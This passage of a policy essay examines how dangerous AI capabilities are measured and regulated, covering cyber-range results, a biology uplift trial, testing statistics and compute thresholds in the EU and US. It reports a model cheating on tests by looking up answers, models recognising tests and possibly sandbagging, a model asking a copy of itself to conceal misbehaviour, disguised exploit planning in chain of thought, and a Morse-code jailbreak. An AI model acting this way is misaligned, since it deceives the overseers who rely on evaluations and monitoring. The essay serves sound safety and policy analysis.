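| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range of reliable measurement |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and the middle interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. If a law required special precautions for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first treatment and covered under the other two.

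There are reasonable objections to all three ways of scoring an attempt in which the model looked up the answer. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. Counting it as a failure ignores that finding a flaw in a testing system is itself a form of hacking, one of the abilities regulators worry about. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

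METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement made after the test had failed, and a regulator would have to decide whether to accept it.

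Even a model that did not cheat could have been hard to measure, because tests are running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Similarly, only six of AISI's shorter hacking tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models of spring 2026 completed nearly all of those. Without the token limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. Such tests can show that a model has passed a certain level but not by how much.

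### A harder test, and a missing warning

AISI responded by building harder simulations. The hardest, "Zero Energy", imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger defences than "The Last Ones", and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

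On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, with their safeguards against hacking switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that this model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test had taken five months to design and build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

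GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, failed every time. This matters for the threshold step because companies and regulators often hope to set a threshold well below the point of danger, so that a weaker "precursor" ability triggers it while there is still time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can predict how much more training will take a model from the precursor to the dangerous ability, or whether there is any gap at all. On "Zero Energy" the success rate went from zero for the older model to 100% for the later ones, so a regulator watching only that number would have had no warning.

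Counting partial progress can help predict what later models will do. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of "The Last Ones" without finishing the attack, which was a fair sign that some later model would finish it. But AISI had that evidence and built the next test itself, and it still misjudged how long that test would remain useful.

### From a score to harm in the world

The last step of the chain is often the weakest, and it can overstate or understate the danger. "Zero Energy" had automated protection on its machines, but no staff to defend them or respond to an alarm. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. All of this made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company.

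Other facts suggest that the test understated the danger. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide might improve them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also said that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could escape a capable security team. The test therefore leaves little doubt that the models are skilled attackers, but regulators can't use it to calculate how many hospitals criminals would shut down with them.

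In biology, researchers have tried to measure the last step directly. By mid-2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Many people inferred that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. That depends on uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested for uplift in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

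Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks similar to the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

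Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the rates practically equal. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

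So the models may have made novices a little worse at the tasks or more than twice as good. So few people finished that the trial was too small to narrow this down. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completion.

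The study's design could also lead it to overestimate or underestimate the danger. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, both of which would stop many real novices. But they had only four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

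The trial is still valuable as evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 turned novices into virologists. A regulator who had looked only at the written tests would probably have expected a much larger effect, and people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But the trial can't show that a model released a year later is safe, and it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do. Experts also disagree on how much uplift would be too much. A factor of 1.4 might be tolerable if hardly anyone attempts such misuse, but alarming if many people do.

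### Models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The clue may be in the task itself, such as an invented company name or a network with no real users. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability by failing on purpose, or behave better than it would in normal use.

METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often it occurred. A figure would be hard to interpret because testers can most easily count the cases in which a model writes that it may be in a test, and a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

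A more general argument is that no amount of outside observation can establish whether a model is safe. Imagine two versions of Kestrel. The first never attacks a real hospital. The second has a component that recognises test inputs and passes them to an exact copy of the first version, but on all other inputs it attacks whenever it can. The two versions give the same answers on every test that the second recognises, so no score calculated from those answers can distinguish them, however many such tests are added.

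Even if real models don't work like this, the example shows that a clean test record is evidence about normal use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. The record itself cannot establish that. The same is true of every product, but the assumption is usually easy to accept, because a product such as a bridge cannot detect an inspection and change its behaviour. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the well-known exception, because their software recognised the official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. The fraud came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads.

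Observing models in normal use can help in the same way, but only after that use has begun. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company had uncovered incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Because the bad behaviour was fairly open, METR thought OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But METR added that it might become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator therefore can't use a falling rate of observed misbehaviour as a pass mark, because it could mean either that models are behaving better or that they are hiding their misbehaviour better.

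### What looking inside a model adds

If testers can't settle the question from a model's answers, they might look at how it produces them. The easiest place to look is the chain of thought, the text in which many models reason before they answer. Charnock and colleagues point out that it can help testers tell a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. But a model can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a system that planned openly to exploit flaws in how its programming work was scored. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to disguise them. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's practice of not training models on the content of their reasoning in this way.

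Testers can also study the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a request. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that testers with this access can find ways around a model's safeguards that they would miss by sending requests alone. Testers who are allowed to train the model further can also weaken its refusals and see what it can do without them. Both methods bring the score closer to the model's full ability.

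Neither gives the upper bound that a certificate of safety would need. In 2025 *The Singapore Consensus* still listed efficient methods for detecting rare or suppressed abilities as a goal for future research. It also said that scientists largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's frontier models have. Until researchers know what a hidden goal would look like in a model's activations, they may fail to find one because they searched for the wrong thing.

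### How little ten thousand clean trials prove

Even a perfect proxy task and a model that never recognises a test would leave a statistical problem. Suppose testers choose n requests at random from those the model will meet in normal use, and it handles all of them safely. Let p be the chance that it fails on any one request. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, set

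(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model completes n independent trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). After 10,000 clean trials, the model could still fail 3 times in 10,000. If people use it 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the trials can't show it. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million clean trials.

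The bound is much weaker for tests that take a long time. A run of "Zero Energy" can take a day or more, so testers can do only a few. If a model fails ten runs out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence (using the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for so few runs).

Whether 30,000 failures a day would be acceptable depends on what a failure is. That many rude answers probably would be. But if each failure gave somebody usable help with a weapon, even a failure rate far too low for any feasible test to detect would be too high.

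The rule's assumptions also fail in practice, mostly in ways that make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. For example, test requests tend to resemble one another. If testers write 100 basic requests and produce 100 variations of each, they have 10,000 trials. But if a model that handles one variation safely always handles the other 99 safely too, the testers have learned about only 100 cases. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3%, or 3 million failures a day.

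A second problem is that attackers do not choose their requests at random. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a model that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the model's release. Morse code is so rare in ordinary requests that a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include none. But once someone publishes such a weakness, anyone can use it, and their requests will succeed close to 100% of the time.

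Attackers can also keep trying, and they need to succeed only once. If the failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the highest that the clean record allows, someone who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A popular model has enough users for some of them to try that often.

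## How training-compute thresholds work

A legislature that wants rules for frontier models now can't wait for testers to solve these problems. It needs some feature of a model that officials can measure reliably, and most legislatures that have tried have chosen training compute. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model is subject to legal duties or, in some proposals, prohibited. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed.

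The arithmetic used to train a model isn't dangerous in itself, and the case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler (2024) make that case most fully in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer has to choose the size of a model and its training data before training begins, so it can estimate the total compute before anyone could test a model like Kestrel on a practice network. The estimate takes almost no effort, whereas AISI's "Zero Energy" test took five months to build. Outsiders can also check the figure. A company that rents out computing power knows how many chips its customer used and for how long, so it can confirm the total without revealing the customer's data or code.

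Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to cheat. A developer can stay below the threshold by using less computation, but the resulting model will usually be weaker, which is roughly the regulator's aim. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Some of the largest companies have supported the idea. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft paper that suggested a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate.

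### Counting the operations

For language models, a simple approximation gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

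A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the EU's line. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU's line but well short of the 10^26 that American laws use. Meta published these sizes for two of its Llama 3 models in 2024.

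Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters might use 32 billion of them for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half as much as the 70-billion-parameter model needed. Under a law based on total parameters, the trillion-parameter model would rank higher.

Someone who doesn't know the number of parameters and tokens can estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that speed, 5,300 chips would take ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations. Chips in real training runs often achieve only around 40% of their top speed, so 13,000 chips is more realistic. The two methods will rarely agree exactly, and there is no standard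 way of measuring. Heim and Koessler think the details matter little, because the compute used in training has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a measurement error of 20% corresponds to about seven weeks of growth.

The choice of which operations to count matters more. The EU's AI Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute used, and that many developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so somebody would have to keep recalculating the total. They accept that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, but adding 1% to the total would hardly reflect that improvement.

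The argument that post-training is too small to matter is weaker now than it was in 2024, because developers rely on post-training much more. If a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 10% of that for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, the total is just over 10^26. An American law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then cover the model only if it counted the compute used for reinforcement learning.

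### From computation to danger

Training compute can indicate danger only indirectly, through three relationships, each weaker than the one before. More compute reduces a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and greater capability tends to make it riskier.

Researchers have measured the link to prediction error carefully. During pre-training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Scaling laws are formulas that describe how the loss falls as developers use more parameters, data and computation. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best known in 2022. With N parameters and D training tokens,

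loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The 1.69 remains however much computation goes into training, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The formula gives a loss of 1.86 for the 70-billion-parameter model above and 1.82 for the 405-billion-parameter model, so six times the computation reduces the loss by about 2%. The larger model typically assigns the right token a probability of 16.2%, compared with 15.6% for the smaller one. These values only illustrate the pattern, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to much smaller models and different text.

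A difference that small can still matter, because most tokens are easy to predict or depend on chance. A few depend on skill, such as the line of code that makes an attack work, and a model can get much better at predicting those without much change in its average loss. Heim and Koessler claim only that lower loss tends to go with greater capability. That is a fair generalisation about models of very different sizes, but it doesn't reliably predict how good a model is at any particular skill.

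The link from capability to risk is weaker still, because risk also depends on who can use the model and how well potential targets have defended themselves. Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect risk to rise with capability. The first is that many skills help attackers as well as defenders. The second is that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more damage. Neither reason implies a specific compute threshold, and nobody has shown that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

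### Where the laws draw their lines

The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten. At fourfold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs increases tenfold in about 20 months.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force; Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
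| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report training plans, protection of the weights and results of adversarial tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
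| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar to New York, plus independent audits of large developers | Approved in 2026 |
| US FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | House bill under revision |

The EU uses training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates general-purpose models according to what they can do. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in this group.

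A developer can try to rebut the presumption. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The burden of proof is on the developer, and current tests can seldom provide that proof.

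The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk group, using criteria such as its number of users and its test results. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the duties on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. Publishing a model under an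 open licence does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first legal instrument with a compute threshold. It also covered large computing clusters, whatever their owners used them for. President Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025, but state legislators kept its threshold of 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and finds that all three use this threshold to define a frontier model. All three also require large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can impose up to $3 million for later violations.

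When that comparison appeared in June 2026, the Illinois bill still needed the governor's signature. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* described it as recently approved. By September, Representative Lori Trahan's office listed Illinois with California and New York as states with frontier safety laws, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Not every bill with this threshold has passed. California's governor vetoed an earlier one, SB 1047, in 2024. A Utah bill with the same threshold cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

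The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would bring similar duties into federal law. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold. Developers with more revenue and spending would have extra duties, including outside audits. Each violation of the reporting rules could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day.

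In late 2026 Trahan was rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she published a summary of the changes on 19 November, but not the full text. The new version would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes.

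A model can be over the EU's threshold but under the American ones. Suppose Kestrel has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In the EU, its developer would have to notify the Commission and test the model, but none of the American laws would treat it as a frontier model. Neither result depends on how many practice networks Kestrel broke into.

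### How many models are above the lines

Counting the covered models involves guesswork, because leading developers rarely publish the parameters and training tokens of their newest systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute from public information, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the number grows at a constant percentage rate from Epoch's count to that forecast, it will be roughly 50 to 80 in December 2026. The real number could easily be outside this range, which is interpolated between an old count and a forecast. For the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the paper forecasts between 45 and 148 models by the end of 2028.

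Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety measures. This only hints at how many models are above the line, because one company may have several and the Commission did not name the companies it had asked.

Kumar and Manning expect a fixed compute threshold to cover a growing number of new models each year. A relative threshold, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would cover a steadier 14 to 16 a year. A fixed threshold that nobody updates will eventually cover models that are ordinary for their time.

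Regulators could respond by raising the threshold. Heim and Koessler see a case for this because experience may show that models just above it pose little risk, and because cheaper computation brings in smaller developers who can less easily afford to comply. They also see a case for lowering it, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Changes in how many people want to misuse AI, or in how well society can withstand attacks, could justify moving it either way.

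The EU can raise or lower its threshold. The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the responsible official only raise the threshold, so if smaller models turned out to be dangerous, the official would have to ask Congress for a new law. The bill would also require the threshold to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, which no compute threshold is likely to do.

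### A first filter or a final verdict

A training-compute threshold can be used to select models for closer scrutiny or to decide whether they are allowed at all. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, for example, one country might require developers to report and test models trained with more compute than that, while another might ban them. Heim and Koessler generally accept only the first use, but they would let a regulator impose some precautions based on compute alone, provided that it can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

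*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability and risk thresholds. For Kestrel, a compute threshold might be 10^25 FLOP. A capability threshold might be the ability to break into half of a set of practice networks. A risk threshold might forbid any release that raises the yearly chance of a hospital shutdown by more than one percentage point.

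Risk thresholds address the regulator's real concern, and some industries already use them. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to use this way. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds. Under this approach, compute only determines which models to check against them.

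The laws in the table mostly follow this division. Developers whose models cross the threshold must file reports, run tests and take security measures, but they may still sell the models. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the government would need a separate order to stop a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify that order if the developer challenged it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

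Suppose 20 of the hundred models in the earlier example are above a compute threshold, including all three dangerous ones. If the regulator uses the same test on only those 20, it still misses 0.6 dangerous models on average, but it wrongly blocks 1.7 safe ones instead of 9.7. When H is 10B, the expected loss falls from 15.7B to 7.7B, and the regulator runs 80 fewer tests. Banning all 20 would give an expected loss of 17B.

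The ban becomes better than the filter once H exceeds about 25.5B. Heim and Koessler's preference for a filter therefore depends on how good the later scrutiny is. With worse tests or greater harms, the same calculation starts to favour a ban.

Both uses of the threshold also depend on which side of it the dangerous models fall. If one of the three is below it, that model is released untested. With H at 10B, the filter's expected loss is then 15.8B, slightly more than the cost of testing all hundred models.

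## How well model size tracks danger

Training compute measures how much computation goes into training a model, but developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount. They can also make models more capable in ways that training compute doesn't measure, and two models trained with the same amount of compute can pose very different dangers.

### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

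Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so developers need less computation each year to reach a given ability. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from the data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

ln 10 / ln r years.

An ability that first required 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, then requires only 10^25, the European one.

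Ho, Besiroglu and other researchers published the standard estimate in 2024. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates, including a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and all three are roughly three- or fourfold a year.

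Newer estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F as

C = k ln F + b,

where b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that a developer had built in the same way. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta, which gave an average k of 0.168. The yearly factor is therefore exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. But one of the families on its own gives 4 and another gives 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress at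 all, to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett and Thiergart work, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an ability falls after a model first reaches it. For each score on an index of benchmarks, the author drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold in a weighted average. The estimates were erratic, with a 30,000-fold yearly fall at one score and a twofold fall at the next. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

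In the comments on the full post, a critic called the method unreliable and said it would overestimate progress. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks, and models that reason at length need less training compute because they use more for each answer. The critic still came to a similar practical conclusion, agreeing that 3 was too low for catching up and predicting that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in a year.

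Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. The estimates range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300. The author calls the evidence shoddy, but thinks a fall of several times a year is likely because different methods point to it.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
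|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 3× | not compared here | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1 year |
| MIRI, median line | 16× | erratic between scores | 0.8 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | erratic between scores | 0.6 years |

Suppose that in January 2027 a model trained with 10^26 FLOP becomes the first that can break into an ordinary hospital's network on its own. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, other developers could build an equally capable model below the EU's threshold in early 2029. They could do so in spring 2028 if it falls by a factor of 6 each year, and by the end of July 2027 if it falls by a factor of 60. Legislators would have time to revise the threshold under the slowest estimate, but under the fastest they might still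 be discussing the first model when an equally capable one could be built below the threshold.

Cheaper hardware makes the ability affordable to more developers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Heim and Koessler estimated the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at roughly $70 million, leaving out staff and experiments. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the two trends together cut the cost of reaching the same ability by a factor of 3.9 a year. After two years it would be about $4.6 million, which many companies that could not spend $70 million could pay.

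The decline may be slower for small models. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to do equally well at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If improvements usually help large training runs most, developers far below the threshold gain less from them than the averages suggest. But the experiments were tiny, and the researchers extrapolated their results only to 10^23 FLOP, 1% of the EU's threshold.

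Meanwhile, as Kumar and Manning forecast, an unrevised threshold covers more and more ordinary models. It therefore gets worse in both directions.

### Ability that the count leaves out

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of the computation used to train a model, according to an article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. More pre-training fairly reliably meant a more capable model. The article describes how that link has weakened, using as its main example o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

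On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 in its strongest setting scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The writers think the extra training that produced o1 took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would hardly have changed the scores. Both the compute figure and the assumption that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o are their best guesses. In their second example, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero in a mathematics competition from about 10% to 71%, with a fifth as much compute as the pre-training.

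A law can include post-training in the compute total, as the EU's does, but it will still count an operation of reasoning training the same as one of pre-training, although reasoning training may add far more ability per operation. Weighting the two differently would require knowing how much ability each kind of training adds. According to the article, researchers understand this poorly, especially because the methods affect one another.

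OpenAI's GPT-5 shows the effect among the largest models. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025, though OpenAI has not published either figure. Ho and colleagues scored GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4.5's at 2.09, a difference about as large as the best models' improvement in a year. A regulator who could test only one of them and chose the one trained with more compute would probably have tested the weaker model.

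Part of o1's improvement came from the reasoning itself, which uses computation after training, each time the model answers a question. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation for each answer typically makes up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and programming, they estimated that 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

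If Kestrel's developer had trained it with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, a user with enough computing power might therefore get results like those of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, each of these answers would cost between $1 and $10. That is too much for a free chatbot with millions of users, but a small expense for a gang that expects a ransom from a hospital.

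These gains do level off. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that someone who gave a model at GPT-4's level 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to use most of it until developers found ways for the model to benefit from it. The paper also explains that a legislature can't easily fix the threshold by counting this computation, because the total would depend partly on how people use the model. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

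Distillation creates a different gap between a model's training compute and its capability, because much of the compute goes into training the teacher model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume that reusing an existing model in this way cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. A student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold, might then be about as capable as a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25.

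The EU counts the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data, but rules generally leave out the computation used to train the teacher model. If the same company owns both models and the teacher is above the threshold, the regulator at least knows about the company. It may know nothing if the student's developer collected the teacher's answers as a paying customer, or if the teacher was also below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos found that neither the EU's Act nor the American executive order specified how to treat a student when its teacher was also below the threshold.

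They also describe how developers can save between 20% and 76% of the compute by enlarging a trained model and continuing its training, instead of starting again. With a 76% saving, a model that would have needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch needs 9.6 × 10^24, which is just below the EU's threshold.

Tools can raise a model's ability without further training. Claude Code, for example, gives Anthropic's models access to files and other software, which makes them much better at programming. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists computation at the time of use, distillation and cheap fine-tuning as weaknesses of training-compute thresholds, almost two years after critics raised them.

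These savings are hard to combine because the yearly rates of algorithmic progress already include some of them. A distilled model that does well on benchmarks, for example, looks like a gain in efficiency. Multiplying all the factors together would therefore overstate how small a dangerous model can be. But each of them moves capable models below a fixed threshold.

### Small specialists and different safeguards

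General-purpose language models need a lot of computation partly because they have to learn so many things. A model that learns only about proteins or DNA needs much less. For this reason, President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

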